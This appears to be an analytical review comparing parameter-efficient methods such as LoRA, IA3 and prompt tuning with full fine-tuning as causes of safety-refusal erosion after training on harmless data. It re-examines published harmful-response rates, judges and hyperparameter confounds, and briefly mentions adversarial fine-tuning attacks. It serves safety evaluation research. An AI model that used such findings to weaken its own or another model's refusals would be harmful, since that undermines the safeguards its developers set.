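# Parameter-Efficient versus Full Fine-Tuning and the Loss of Safety Behavior on Harmless Data

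## What full and parameter-efficient fine-tuning change in a model

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing neural network on a smaller set of examples chosen for some purpose, such as turning a general chat model into a customer-service assistant, a coding aid or a tutor. Many developers train their chat models to refuse certain requests, such as those for malware or help with fraud. An *aligned model* here means a chat model that has had this training and that the user has not yet fine-tuned. A user can adapt such a model with *full fine-tuning*, which may change all of its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output), or with *parameter-efficient fine-tuning* (PEFT), which freezes the weights and trains a small number of added parameters. The question is whether PEFT preserves the model's refusals better than full fine-tuning does.

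Most published PEFT models use LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, read the configuration files of 49,982 PEFT models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of open models, and found that 48,007 of them, or 96%, used LoRA. Prompt tuning came next with 640. These counts leave out models that companies keep private. Much of LoRA's appeal is that it needs less memory and storage. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), who introduced the method in *LoRA*, cut the memory needed to train the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the file they had to save for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A file ten thousand times smaller than the model may still harm it. Taraghi and colleagues write that people often treat PEFT as a cheap and safe way to customize a model, and they call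 that assumption unreliable.

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data are harmless. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave Llama-2-7b-Chat, a 7-billion-parameter aligned model from Meta, one pass of full fine-tuning over Alpaca, a widely used set of general instructions and answers. The share of harmful test prompts that the model fully complied with rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. *Benign fine-tuning* is training on data with no harmful content and no harmful aim. *Safety erosion* is the increase in harmful answers after benign fine-tuning, compared with the same model before it.

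### Full fine-tuning

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A fine-tuning set consists of pairs, each with a prompt x and the answer y that the user would like to see. Full fine-tuning starts from the existing weights, Φ₀, and looks for a change ΔΦ that makes the wanted answers more probable. In symbols, it maximizes

Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎)

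where yₜ is the t-th token of the answer and y₍<ₜ₎ stands for the tokens before it. The training program works out, for each weight, which direction of change would raise this sum, moves the weight a little that way, and repeats. The learning rate sets how far each step goes. ΔΦ has as many entries as the model has weights, so about seven billion for Llama-2-7B.

The fine-tuning loss is a sum over only the training examples. If none of the prompts is harmful, no term in the sum rewards the model for refusing, so a weight that matters both for refusing and for writing good summaries will change in whatever way improves the summaries. Qi and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the erosion they saw, and both are consistent with this account. The model may forget its earlier safety training, or the pressure to be helpful may conflict with the training to be harmless.

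If a weight matrix is W₀ before fine-tuning and W after, the *update* is ΔW = W − W₀. Full fine-tuning places no restriction on the form of ΔW.

### LoRA

LoRA restricts the form of ΔW. Llama-2-7B, like similar models, is a stack of layers. Each of its 32 layers has an attention part, which lets a token draw information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Attention uses four weight matrices, called query, key, value and output. Each takes a list of numbers x and computes h = W₀x. In Llama-2-7B, the query and value matrices each take in 4096 numbers and output 4096.

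Hu and colleagues started from a hypothesis: the change a model needs in order to learn a new task is simple, in the sense that a matrix of low rank can express it. So they wrote the update as a product of two thin matrices. If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and

ΔW = (α/r) · BA,  so that  h = W₀x + (α/r) · BAx

W₀ stays frozen, and training adjusts only A and B. A starts with random entries and B with zeros, so ΔW is initially zero and the model begins training with exactly its old behavior.

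The number r is the *rank*. A turns the 4096 numbers in x into r numbers, and B turns those r numbers back into 4096. With r = 16, the update depends on x only through 16 numbers. Each row of A picks out one direction in the input, and the matching column of B writes one direction into the output. The layer treats any part of the input at right angles to all 16 rows of A as it did before fine-tuning.

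Rank does not limit the size of the update, though. Hu and colleagues measured the size of a GPT-3 query matrix and of its updates by the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries). The matrix had a norm of 61.95, the update trained at rank 4 had a norm of 6.91, and the one trained at rank 64 had a norm of 3.57. The lower-rank update was therefore almost twice as large as the higher-rank one, although this comparison covers only one matrix in one model.

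The *scaling factor* α affects the size of the update, which is multiplied by α/r. Dividing by r roughly compensates for the extra terms that a higher rank adds to the product, so a user who changes the rank need not search for a new learning rate. Hu and colleagues set α to the first rank they tried and did not tune it. They also note that with Adam, the usual training algorithm, changing α has roughly the same effect as changing the learning rate. If α is 16, the multiplier is 2 at rank 8 and 0.25 at rank 64, so an experimenter who raises the rank and holds α fixed has probably changed the size of the update as well as the number of its directions.

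*Target modules* are the matrices that get a pair A and B. All the others keep ΔW = 0. In most of their experiments, Hu and colleagues attached LoRA to the query and value matrices and froze the feed-forward part for simplicity. Other users include feed-forward matrices too. The choice of target modules can matter more than rank. On WikiSQL, a test of turning questions into database queries, GPT-3 with rank-8 LoRA reached 70.4% accuracy when they targeted only the query matrices, 73.8% with query and value, and 74.0% with all four attention matrices. Raising the rank from 1 to 64 changed accuracy by no more than about two points in any of these three set-ups.

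LoRA can express roughly what full fine-tuning can if a user attaches it to every weight matrix, raises the rank r to the full rank of each matrix, and also trains the bias terms.

### Counting the parameters

For a matrix with n_in inputs and n_out outputs, LoRA trains r × (n_in + n_out) numbers, a formula that appears in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) among other places. Take Llama-2-7B with r = 16 and the query and value matrices as targets. Each matrix needs 2 × 4096 × 16 = 131,072 parameters. There are two such matrices in each of 32 layers, so the total is

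2 × 4096 × 16 × 2 × 32 = 8,388,608

or about 8.4 million, near 0.12% of the model. A published figure gives a check on this. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA-Adapter*, list 4.2 million trained parameters for Alpaca-LoRA, a LoRA fine-tune of the first LLaMA-7B, which has the same number of layers. The formula gives that number at rank 8.

The 0.12% is the share of numbers that training adjusts, but a much larger share of the original weights can end up different. To run the model at full speed, users usually merge the adapter, which means computing W₀ + (α/r)BA and storing the result. BA has a rank of at most 16, but it is a full 4096 × 4096 matrix, and in general all 16.8 million of its entries are nonzero. Across 64 matrices, merging therefore alters roughly 1.07 billion weights, about 15% of the model.

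### Adapters, soft prompts and IA3

LoRA has several older and newer relatives, and they differ a good deal in what they touch.

The original *adapters* are small two-layer networks, with a nonlinear step between the layers, inserted between existing parts of the model. All the original weights stay frozen. Hu and colleagues found that the added layers slowed GPT-2 medium by 20 to 30% when it handled one input at a time. People now also call a LoRA file an adapter, and Taraghi and colleagues group LoRA and IA3 together as "adapter-based" methods.

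*Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (Liu, Tam and colleagues, 2022) introduced IA3, which learns three vectors per layer and multiplies the keys, the values and the inner feed-forward activations by them, entry by entry, while every original weight stays frozen. The vectors start at one, so the model at first behaves exactly as before. For an 11-billion-parameter model they took up 4.2 megabytes, which is about a million numbers. After training, a user can fold the rescaling into the weights, since multiplying a matrix's output entry by entry is the same as multiplying its rows. Despite having so few parameters, IA3 can produce a full-rank update by rescaling each row of a matrix by a different amount, which LoRA at r = 16 can't do even with many times as many parameters.

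*Soft-prompt methods* leave all of the model's weights unchanged and instead train vectors that the model processes along with the user's text.

Prompt tuning is the simplest of these methods. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) froze the whole model and trained only a few vectors, which they placed before the vectors representing the input's words. The trained vectors need not correspond to any real word. For an 11-billion-parameter model, five of them contain 20,480 parameters, less than 1/400 of the LoRA count above.

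Prefix tuning goes deeper into the model by training a prefix at every layer, so each later token can attend to vectors that no text could have produced (Li and Liang, 2021, *Prefix-Tuning*). The model's own weights stay frozen, and the prefix has about 0.1% as many parameters. Training the prefix directly was unstable and very sensitive to the learning rate, so Li and Liang generated it with an auxiliary network during training and discarded the network afterwards.

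*GPT Understands, Too* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) proposed P-tuning, in which a small auxiliary network produces the trainable vectors, and these can go among the words of the input as well as in front of them. The paper uses the name both for training with the model's weights frozen, as in its tests of factual knowledge, and for training the vectors and the model together, as on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. Only the version with frozen weights counts as PEFT.

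Despite its name, LLaMA-Adapter is closer to prefix tuning than to the original adapters. Zhang and colleagues froze all of LLaMA-7B and added trainable vectors only in its topmost layers. They also gave the vectors a gate, a learned multiplier that starts at zero, so the vectors have no influence at first and gain it gradually. The method adds 1.2 million trainable parameters.

Prompt tuning, prefix tuning, frozen P-tuning and LLaMA-Adapter leave all the weights that the developer trained for safety unchanged (ΔW = 0). If a model refuses less after fine-tuning with one of these methods, the added vectors must have caused this by changing its activations (the numbers that pass between layers as it runs).

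### How researchers measure safety

Researchers measure safety by sending the model harmful requests and recording how often it complies. Qi and colleagues wrote a set of 330 such requests, now known as HEx-PHI, with 30 in each of 11 categories. They drew the categories, which include malware, fraud and economic harm, from the usage policies of Meta and OpenAI.

Then another language model, the *judge*, usually scores the answers. Qi and colleagues used GPT-4. For each answer, they gave it the usage policy, the request, the answer and a scoring guide, and told it to reason step by step before giving a score from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means that the tested model declined or steered the conversation elsewhere. A 2 means it gave a warning or some general, impartial information. A 3 means it engaged with the request without due caution, though not in a glaringly harmful way. A 4 means it produced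 plainly prohibited content that fell short of what the user wanted, and a 5 means it did everything the user asked.

This gives two summary numbers. The *harmfulness score* is the average over all prompts. The *harmful-response rate* is the share of prompts that a model answers harmfully according to a stated judge. Qi and colleagues count only scores of 5 and call it the harmfulness rate, while other papers call it attack success rate. Two models can have the same harmfulness score but different harmful-response rates. A model that fully answers half the prompts and refuses the other half averages 3, as does a model that gives a careless, middling answer to every prompt. If only scores of 5 count, the first model's harmful-response rate is 50% and the second's is zero.

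The *refusal rate* is the share of harmful prompts that the model declines. Some researchers measure it without a judge by searching each answer for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counting any answer without one as harmful. This is fast and cheap, but the results can differ from a judge's. After GPT-3.5 Turbo was fine-tuned for one pass over Alpaca, the phrase search counted 44.55% of its answers as harmful, while GPT-4, acting as the judge, gave 31.8% of them a harmfulness score of 5.

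A model's harmful-response rate before fine-tuning also varies with the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was 5.5% under the system prompt that goes with the Alpaca instruction set and 4.5% under the one for Dolly, another instruction set. Qi and colleagues therefore kept the same system prompt for the model before and after training. Comparing raw rates across papers is of little use, and it is safer to compare how much each model's rate changed from its own starting point.

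### Two opposed expectations

One expectation is that fewer trained parameters should disturb less. The model was safe at its original weights, so a method that keeps it near them ought to keep it safe. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, prove a version of this. Let G be the safety gap, by which they mean how much worse the model predicts its original safety-training answers than the best possible model would. If fine-tuning keeps the weights within a distance ε of the aligned ones, then

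G(after) ≤ G(before) + L · ε

where L measures how sharply the fit to the safety data can change in that neighborhood. When they trained Llama-2-7B with a stronger penalty on distance, the gap did come out smaller, though the model also learned less of the new task. (Their stand-in for safety data was a general instruction set, so the experiment is really about how well a model retains earlier training.)

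The bound, however, depends on how far the weights move, not on how many parameters are trained. A LoRA run with a high learning rate or a large α may move further from the original weights than a full fine-tuning run with conservative settings. Where L is large, even a small move could do a lot of damage.

LoRA could instead erode safety as much as full fine-tuning does. Refusal may depend on only a few directions inside the model, in which case 16 directions in each of 64 matrices would be more than enough to change it. Results on ordinary tasks make this at least plausible. GPT-3 with rank-1 LoRA on its query and value matrices reached 73.4% on WikiSQL, against 73.8% for full fine-tuning, so training one direction per matrix worked nearly as well as training all 175 billion weights. Writing database queries is different from refusing a request for malware, but if refusal is as easy to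 shift, the number of trained parameters would be a poor guide to the risk.

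## Direct comparisons of full and parameter-efficient fine-tuning

The simplest test of whether PEFT protects refusals is to fine-tune one aligned model on the same harmless data with PEFT and with full fine-tuning, then send both versions the same harmful requests. Qi and colleagues did this in an appendix to their 2023 paper. They trained Llama-2-7b-Chat for one epoch on Alpaca with full fine-tuning and with three PEFT methods, and GPT-4 rated the answers to their 330 harmful prompts. The harmful-response rate is the share of answers that received the top harmfulness score of 5.

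| Method | Learning rate | Batch size | Harmfulness score | Harmful-response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | – | – | 1.05 | 0.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.00002 | 128 | 1.79 | 16.1% |
| LoRA | 0.0001 | 16 | 2.18 | 25.2% |
| LLaMA-Adapter | 0.01 | 16 | 2.38 | 26.4% |
| Prefix tuning | 0.01 | 16 | 2.20 | 24.8% |

All three PEFT methods did worse than full fine-tuning on both measures. The original model did everything the user asked on one of the 330 prompts, the fully fine-tuned model on 53, and the PEFT models on 82 to 87.

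The increase in harmful answers over the original model is much clearer than the difference between methods. LLaMA-Adapter and prefix tuning leave all the original weights unchanged, yet the model went from fully answering one harmful prompt to fully answering more than 80. So freezing the weights doesn't by itself preserve refusals. The table also suggests that PEFT is worse than full fine-tuning, but that is harder to establish.

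### How much of the gap could be chance

A rate measured on 330 prompts is only an estimate of how the model would behave on harmful requests in general. The standard error measures how far such an estimate is likely to be off by chance. For the difference between two rates p₁ and p₂, each measured on n prompts, it is roughly

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

With p₁ = 0.161, p₂ = 0.252 and n = 330, this comes to 0.031, or about 3 percentage points. The gap between full fine-tuning and LoRA is 9.1 points, nearly three times as large, so the choice of prompts probably doesn't explain it. Both models answered the same prompts, so if they tend to fail on the same ones, the true standard error is smaller. The three PEFT methods differ from one another by at most 1.6 points, about half a standard error, which gives no reason to rank them.

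The formula leaves out a second kind of chance, which comes from random choices in training, such as the order of the examples and the starting entries of LoRA's matrix A. A number called the seed fixes these choices, so two runs that differ only in their seeds produce different models. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured this variation in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They used LoRA to fine-tune two small chat models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on Alpaca and on Dolly, and repeated every run with five seeds. They tested the models on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests with its own judge model. In the most extreme case, Llama after four passes over Dolly, the harmful-response rate ranged from 73% to 82% depending on the seed.

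The largest range that Fraser and colleagues found across five runs, 9 points, equals the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning in the results from Qi and colleagues. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because one is a worst-case range and the other is a difference between two methods. Fraser and colleagues also saw their widest spreads when the models chose their words partly at random, whereas Qi and colleagues had each model always pick the most probable next token. Five draws from a normal distribution span about 2.3 standard deviations on average, so a 9-point range roughly suggests a standard deviation near 4 points. The difference between two single runs would then have a standard deviation of about 5.5 points, and a 9-point gap would be less than twice that. Qi and colleagues give one figure per method, with no spread across seeds, so chance in training could explain part of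 their gap, though the choice of prompts explains little of it.

### A different recipe for each method

A bigger problem is that Qi and colleagues trained the four methods under different settings. To imitate an ordinary user, they gave each method its officially recommended hyperparameters (the settings chosen before training starts). The learning rate was five times as high for LoRA as for full fine-tuning, and 500 times as high for LLaMA-Adapter and prefix tuning. These ratios mean less than they seem to, because a step of a given size has quite different effects on the model when it changes a prefix vector and when it changes an original weight.

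Batch size is the number of examples the training program averages over before each step. After Qi and colleagues removed the safety-related examples from Alpaca, about 50,000 remained. One pass through the data therefore took roughly 390 steps for full fine-tuning, at batch size 128, and 3,100 steps for PEFT, at batch size 16. The PEFT models had eight times as many steps in which to drift.

Qi and colleagues also ran full fine-tuning at other settings, in a separate experiment, which makes it possible to check how much this matters. These are the harmful-response rates after one pass over Alpaca, all with full fine-tuning:

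| Learning rate | Batch size 16 | Batch size 32 | Batch size 64 | Batch size 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 23.6% | 20.6% | 15.8% | 16.1% |
| 0.00005 | 46.4% | 37.9% | 31.5% | 34.2% |

At batch size 16 and the lower learning rate, full fine-tuning gave a harmful-response rate of 23.6%, compared with 25.2% for LoRA at the same batch size. Both had a harmfulness score of 2.18. This narrows the 9-point gap to 1.6 points, about half a standard error. At the higher learning rate and the same batch size, full fine-tuning reached 46.4%, far above any of the PEFT methods. Full fine-tuning therefore ranged from 15.8% to 46.4% on the same model and data, and all three PEFT results fall inside that range.

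This doesn't show that the two methods are equally safe. Batch size 16 matches the number of steps but not the learning rate, and there is no corresponding grid for LoRA. A LoRA run at batch size 128 or a lower learning rate might have given a rate far below 25.2%, or one close to it. The grid does show that changing one method's settings can affect the result more than switching methods. Settings also mattered in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025), which used harmless examples picked for their effect on safety. Harmfulness rose with the learning rate until it levelled off, and it tended to peak at batch sizes between 10 and 20. If that holds for Alpaca, the 2023 PEFT runs used about the worst batch size for safety.

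The comparison has two other gaps. Qi and colleagues list the learning rate, batch size and number of passes for LoRA, but not the rank, scaling factor or target modules, so readers can't work out how large an update the LoRA run could make. They also don't report how well each of the four models learned from Alpaca. If LoRA learned more from the data than full fine-tuning did in 390 steps, the extra learning may explain some of its extra safety erosion.

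According to the table, someone who fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat in 2023 by following the published recipe for their chosen method would have ended up with a less safe model if they chose PEFT over full fine-tuning. This does not show that restricting the update to a few parameters made the model less safe.

The order reversed on the paper's adversarial identity data, where the harmful-response rate was 72.1% after full fine-tuning, 67.3% after LoRA, 13.9% after LLaMA-Adapter and 0% after prefix tuning. Qi and colleagues took the role of an attacker here and searched for the settings that worked best for each method instead of using the recommended ones. Because both the data and the settings changed, it isn't clear which caused the reversal, but the result makes a fixed ranking of the methods hard to believe.

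A ranking of the methods after one pass over the data may also not hold after five, since studies disagree on how safety changes during training, even for LoRA. Qi and colleagues compared the methods after a single pass over Alpaca. When they continued full fine-tuning, the harmful-response rate was 16.7% after three passes and 13.0% after five, so it had stopped rising early. In the LoRA runs of Fraser and colleagues, the rate rose or stayed elevated as training continued. In the LoRA runs of *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), safety generally got worse over the first two passes and then recovered, though the outcome also depended on the benchmark and the judge.

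### Newer comparisons

Searches for experiments from 2025 and 2026 that compared full and parameter-efficient fine-tuning on harmless data found only two papers, both of which include full fine-tuning as a baseline or a side experiment. Neither gives results for Gemma, Qwen 3 or any model above 8 billion parameters. Such comparisons are probably rare partly because full fine-tuning needs far more memory. Taraghi and colleagues compare PEFT methods with one another but don't test full fine-tuning.

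The better controlled of the two comparisons is in *SC-LoRA* (2025), which proposes a new way to initialize LoRA and uses ordinary LoRA and full fine-tuning as baselines. Luo, Kuang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass over Samsum, a set of 14,732 conversations with summaries. They used the same learning rate (0.00002), batch size (128), optimizer and schedule for full fine-tuning and LoRA. DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, scored answers to the same 330 prompts that Qi and colleagues wrote, also on a scale from 1 to 5.

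This time LoRA was safer than full fine-tuning. The harmful-response rate rose from 1.2% before fine-tuning to 5.5% after full fine-tuning and 2.4% after LoRA. The harmfulness score rose from 1.10 to 1.36 after full fine-tuning and 1.18 after LoRA. The two fine-tuned models summarized about equally well. Their ROUGE-1 scores, which measure word overlap with a reference summary, rose from 24.1 to 51.4 with full fine-tuning and 50.3 with LoRA.

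The counts behind this are small. The fully fine-tuned model gave 18 answers with the top harmfulness score, the LoRA model 8 and the original model 4. The difference of 3.0 points between full fine-tuning and LoRA is about twice its standard error, so it is suggestive at best, and Luo and colleagues ran everything with one seed. Two LoRA variants designed for faster learning, PiSSA and one mode of a method called CorDA, gave 14 and 11 such answers. PiSSA trains exactly as many parameters as ordinary LoRA, but its adapter starts at the main components of the original weight matrix instead of at zero. The test detected little or no protection from PiSSA compared with full fine-tuning.

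The LoRA arm used rank 128, with adapters in the attention and feed-forward layers. This gave it 320 million trainable parameters, almost 5% of the model and nearly forty times the 8.4 million of a rank-16 setup on the query and value matrices. That LoRA did well even at this size suggests that safety does not depend simply on how few parameters a user trains.

Unlike the 2023 experiment, this one uses the same settings for full fine-tuning and LoRA, but the same learning rate doesn't have the same effect on both. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025), a paper about training models on safety data, used a learning rate for LoRA ten times as high as the one for full fine-tuning. Too high a rate tended to make full fine-tuning wipe out what the model knew, and too low a rate often made LoRA learn slowly. Luo and colleagues also describe ordinary LoRA as slow to converge because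 of how it is initialized. A rate that suits full fine-tuning may therefore leave the LoRA model safer simply because it has changed less from its starting point.

The ROUGE scores are weak evidence against this explanation. Luo and colleagues suggest that summarization is simple enough for one pass to bring nearly every method close to its best score. If so, a model could keep changing after reaching that score, and ROUGE wouldn't show it.

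They fully fine-tuned with the same official recipe as Qi and colleagues. For LoRA, however, they used a learning rate five times lower than in 2023 and a batch size eight times larger, and LoRA went from the worse method to the better one. The data and the judge also changed, so this is only a hint that the settings were responsible.

Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026) report much larger gaps in the other recent comparison, *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*. They propose a way to repair safety after fine-tuning and test it on both LoRA and fully fine-tuned models. They measured harmful-response rates on AdvBench, a public set of harmful instructions, using Meta's classifier Llama Guard 3 and human review. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the rate was 0.0% before fine-tuning, 21.4% after LoRA and 52.0% after full fine-tuning. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the rates were 1.4%,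 25.5% and 42.0%, in the same order.

These results favor LoRA by 31 and 17 points, but I would treat both with caution, especially the first. Bach and colleagues report that the LoRA runs made one pass over Dolly, with rank 32 on the query and value matrices, a learning rate of 0.0002 and a batch size of 128. They don't give a learning rate for the full fine-tuning runs or explicitly say that those runs used Dolly. If the full runs also used 0.0002, that was ten times the official rate for full fine-tuning of Llama-2.

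On ARC-Challenge, a test of mostly four-choice science questions, the original Llama-2 model scored 43.3%, the LoRA model 44.4%, and the fully fine-tuned model 21.4%, which is no better than guessing. The full fine-tuning was probably too aggressive, and the loss of refusals may be part of the same damage. A result from Qi and colleagues also suggests that something went wrong. They fully fine-tuned Llama-2 on Alpaca with the official recipe and found a harmful-response rate of 5.2% on AdvBench, a tenth of what Bach and colleagues report. The training data may differ and the judging methods certainly do (Qi and colleagues searched for stock phrases in this test), but a tenfold difference is a lot to attribute to those factors.

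The Llama-3.1 result is harder to dismiss. The fully fine-tuned model scored 51.6% on ARC-Challenge, the LoRA model 51.2% and the original 52.0%, so there is no sign of general damage. Bach and colleagues say that they evaluated on 382 AdvBench prompts, but no whole number of answers out of 382 gives either 42.0% or 25.5%. Both percentages are possible with 200 prompts. In that case, the standard error of the difference would be 4.7 points, and the 16.5-point gap would still be three and a half times as large. Prompt sampling is therefore an unlikely explanation here too, and the main doubt is about the missing settings.

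The repair results show the same pattern. The same procedure lowered the harmful-response rate of the LoRA models from 21.4% to 0.0% for Llama-2 and from 25.5% to 3.0% for Llama-3.1. It lowered the rate of the fully fine-tuned models from 52.0% to 22.5% and from 42.0% to 10.5%, respectively. The fully fine-tuned models had higher rates before the repair, and the repair reduced those rates by a smaller proportion. Bach and colleagues also fully fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B, but they report a harmful-response rate only for the LoRA version, at 24.7%.

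On Llama-3.1 8B, *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) found the opposite order, with 84.6% for LoRA and 63.3% for full fine-tuning. Its training data contained no harmful content but were used for an attack, so they fall outside benign fine-tuning.

The table below lists the comparisons on benign data. Its second row pairs Qi and colleagues' LoRA run with their separate full fine-tuning run at the same batch size.

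| Source | Model and data | Settings | Judge | Before | Full | LoRA | Safer method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, official recipes | Llama-2-7b-Chat, Alpaca | Full: rate 0.00002, batch 128. LoRA: rate 0.0001, batch 16. | GPT-4 | 0.3% | 16.1% | 25.2% | Full |
| Qi and colleagues, same batch size | Llama-2-7b-Chat, Alpaca | Full: rate 0.00002, batch 16. LoRA: as above. | GPT-4 | 0.3% | 23.6% | 25.2% | No clear difference |
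| Luo and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-Chat, Samsum | Both: rate 0.00002, batch 128. LoRA rank 128. | DeepSeek-V3 | 1.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% | LoRA, by 10 answers |
| Bach and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat, Dolly for LoRA | LoRA: rate 0.0002, batch 128, rank 32. Full: not given. | Llama Guard 3 and human review | 0.0% | 52.0% | 21.4% | LoRA, but the full model is damaged |
| Bach and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Dolly for LoRA | As in the row above | Llama Guard 3 and human review | 1.4% | 42.0% | 25.5% | LoRA |

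The newer results tend to favor LoRA, and the one result against it nearly disappears when the batch sizes match. The evidence is tentative, though, because the largest gaps come from a paper that omits the settings for one arm, and the best documented gap rests on ten answers.

### Why rates from separate papers can't fill the gap

Few papers compare LoRA and full fine-tuning directly, though many report results for LoRA. In *HyperSafe* (2026), LoRA raised the average harmful-response rate from 1–5% to 19–31%, and in *SaLoRA* (2025), it weakened the safety of every model tested, even on harmless data. These results confirm that LoRA erodes safety, but comparing them with full fine-tuning results from other papers can't establish whether it does so more or less than full fine-tuning would under the same conditions.

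Differences in judging alone can make such a comparison meaningless. For Llama-2-7B-Chat after LoRA on Alpaca, *Safe LoRA* (2024) reports a harmfulness score of 2.25, close to the 2.18 that Qi and colleagues found with the same method and dataset. But it reports a harmful-response rate of 86.67%, compared with their 25.2%. If 86.67% of the answers had scored 5, the average would have been at least 4.4, so the higher rate must include many answers with low scores. Comparing that rate with the 16.1% for full fine-tuning would make LoRA look five times as dangerous.

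Small differences in the training data also affect safety. Fraser and colleagues had Llama-3.2-1B write its own answers to the questions in Alpaca and Dolly, then fine-tuned the model on those answers. With the same questions and LoRA procedure, the resulting models were much less harmful than those trained on the datasets' own answers. On Dolly, one pass over the self-written answers even made the model slightly safer than it was before fine-tuning. They take this to mean that what the model learns does more damage than the mechanics of fine-tuning. A comparison of full and parameter-efficient fine-tuning therefore needs to use exactly the same examples for both methods.

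### Tuned learning rates and repeated runs

*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) is a good model for a fair test. It compares LoRA and full fine-tuning for training a model to sort prompts into safe and unsafe ones. It measures accuracy at this task, so its results are not direct evidence about safety erosion, but its design addresses most of the problems above. Each method had 15 runs with different seeds, and a difference of less than 2 points in either direction was to count as equivalent.

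The first test was inconclusive, with full fine-tuning ahead by about 2 points. The follow-up changed only the learning rate, which the researchers chose separately for each method using examples excluded from the final scoring. LoRA gained 1.88 points to reach 84.45%, while full fine-tuning lost 0.56 points and fell to 84.07%, making the two equivalent even within a 1-point margin. The standard deviation across LoRA seeds also fell from 1.99 points to 0.65, so an unsuitable learning rate had made LoRA look both worse and less reliable than it was.

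None of the safety-erosion comparisons in the table reports more than one run per arm or a learning rate tuned separately for each method. Doing both would take a lot of compute, since half of the runs would be full fine-tuning, but it would make the results much more informative. If the harmful-response rate varies across seeds as much as it did in the worst case of Fraser and colleagues, the uncertainty in the gap between methods is about 5.5 points with one run per arm and would fall to about 1.4 points with fifteen.

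## Comparisons among parameter-efficient methods

People who lack the memory for full fine-tuning must choose a PEFT method, and nearly all choose LoRA. In Taraghi and colleagues' survey of Hugging Face, LoRA accounted for 96% of PEFT models. The survey also found 608 models with prefix tuning, 448 with P-tuning and 100 with IA3. The soft-prompt methods (prefix tuning, P-tuning and prompt tuning) make up 3.4% of the total, and IA3 makes up 0.2%. These figures don't weight models by downloads, but the imbalance is too large for that to matter much.

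Taraghi and colleagues used this survey to design the largest published comparison of PEFT methods on safety. They took one chat model of 7 or 8 billion parameters from each of four popular families (Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B) and fine-tuned each with LoRA, IA3, prompt tuning and P-tuning. They left out prefix tuning, which is more common than P-tuning or IA3, because their software library did not support it for some of the models. For LoRA, they set the rank to 4, the scaling factor to 16 and dropout (randomly switching off part of the adapter during training) to 0.1, the most common values in the files they had read. They used the library's default settings for the other methods.

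The training data were about 20,800 examples from each of two cleaned conversation sets, UltraChat and UltraFeedback. UltraChat consists of conversations generated with ChatGPT. UltraFeedback contains several answers to each prompt, with GPT-4's scores for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty.

There were six training settings. Four used supervised fine-tuning, the ordinary kind, which makes given answers more probable:

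- one pass over UltraChat at a learning rate of 0.00002
- one pass over UltraFeedback at the same rate
- five passes over UltraFeedback at the same rate
- five passes over UltraFeedback at 0.001

The last two settings used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. Both made five passes over UltraFeedback, with one setting at each learning rate. Taraghi and colleagues ran every combination three times. They could not train Gemma with DPO for technical reasons, so each method had 22 combinations of model and setting, or 66 runs, and the whole study had 264 runs.

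Each model answered the 330 HEx-PHI prompts, and Llama Guard 2, a classifier from Meta, labeled each answer safe or unsafe. The *safety score* is the percentage of answers it labeled safe, which equals 100 minus the harmful-response rate.

### Results by method

Fine-tuning lowered the safety score by 2.58 points on average, which is between 8 and 9 more unsafe answers out of 330. Taraghi and colleagues found that this decline was not statistically significant under the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the changes by size and checks whether the gains and losses balance out.

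That average doesn't describe any one method well, because LoRA and IA3 tended to raise the score while the soft-prompt methods tended to lower it. The effect size in the table is a standardized measure of how far a method moved models from their starting scores. On Taraghi and colleagues' scale, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 is a large one.

| Method | Direction of change | Effect size | p-value | Standard deviation of changes |
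|---|---|---|---|---|
| IA3 | Safer | 0.64 | below 0.05 | 3.08 points |
| LoRA | Safer | 0.40 | 0.059 | 6.64 points |
| Prompt tuning | Less safe | 0.73 | below 0.05 | 4.78 points |
| P-tuning | Less safe | 0.72 | below 0.05 | 10.88 points |

Taraghi and colleagues call LoRA's gain significant, but its p-value of 0.059 misses their own threshold of 0.05. LoRA is better described as causing no detectable harm on average. In pairwise tests, IA3 was safer than both soft-prompt methods, and LoRA was safer than P-tuning. The differences between LoRA and prompt tuning, between LoRA and IA3, and between the two soft-prompt methods were not statistically significant.

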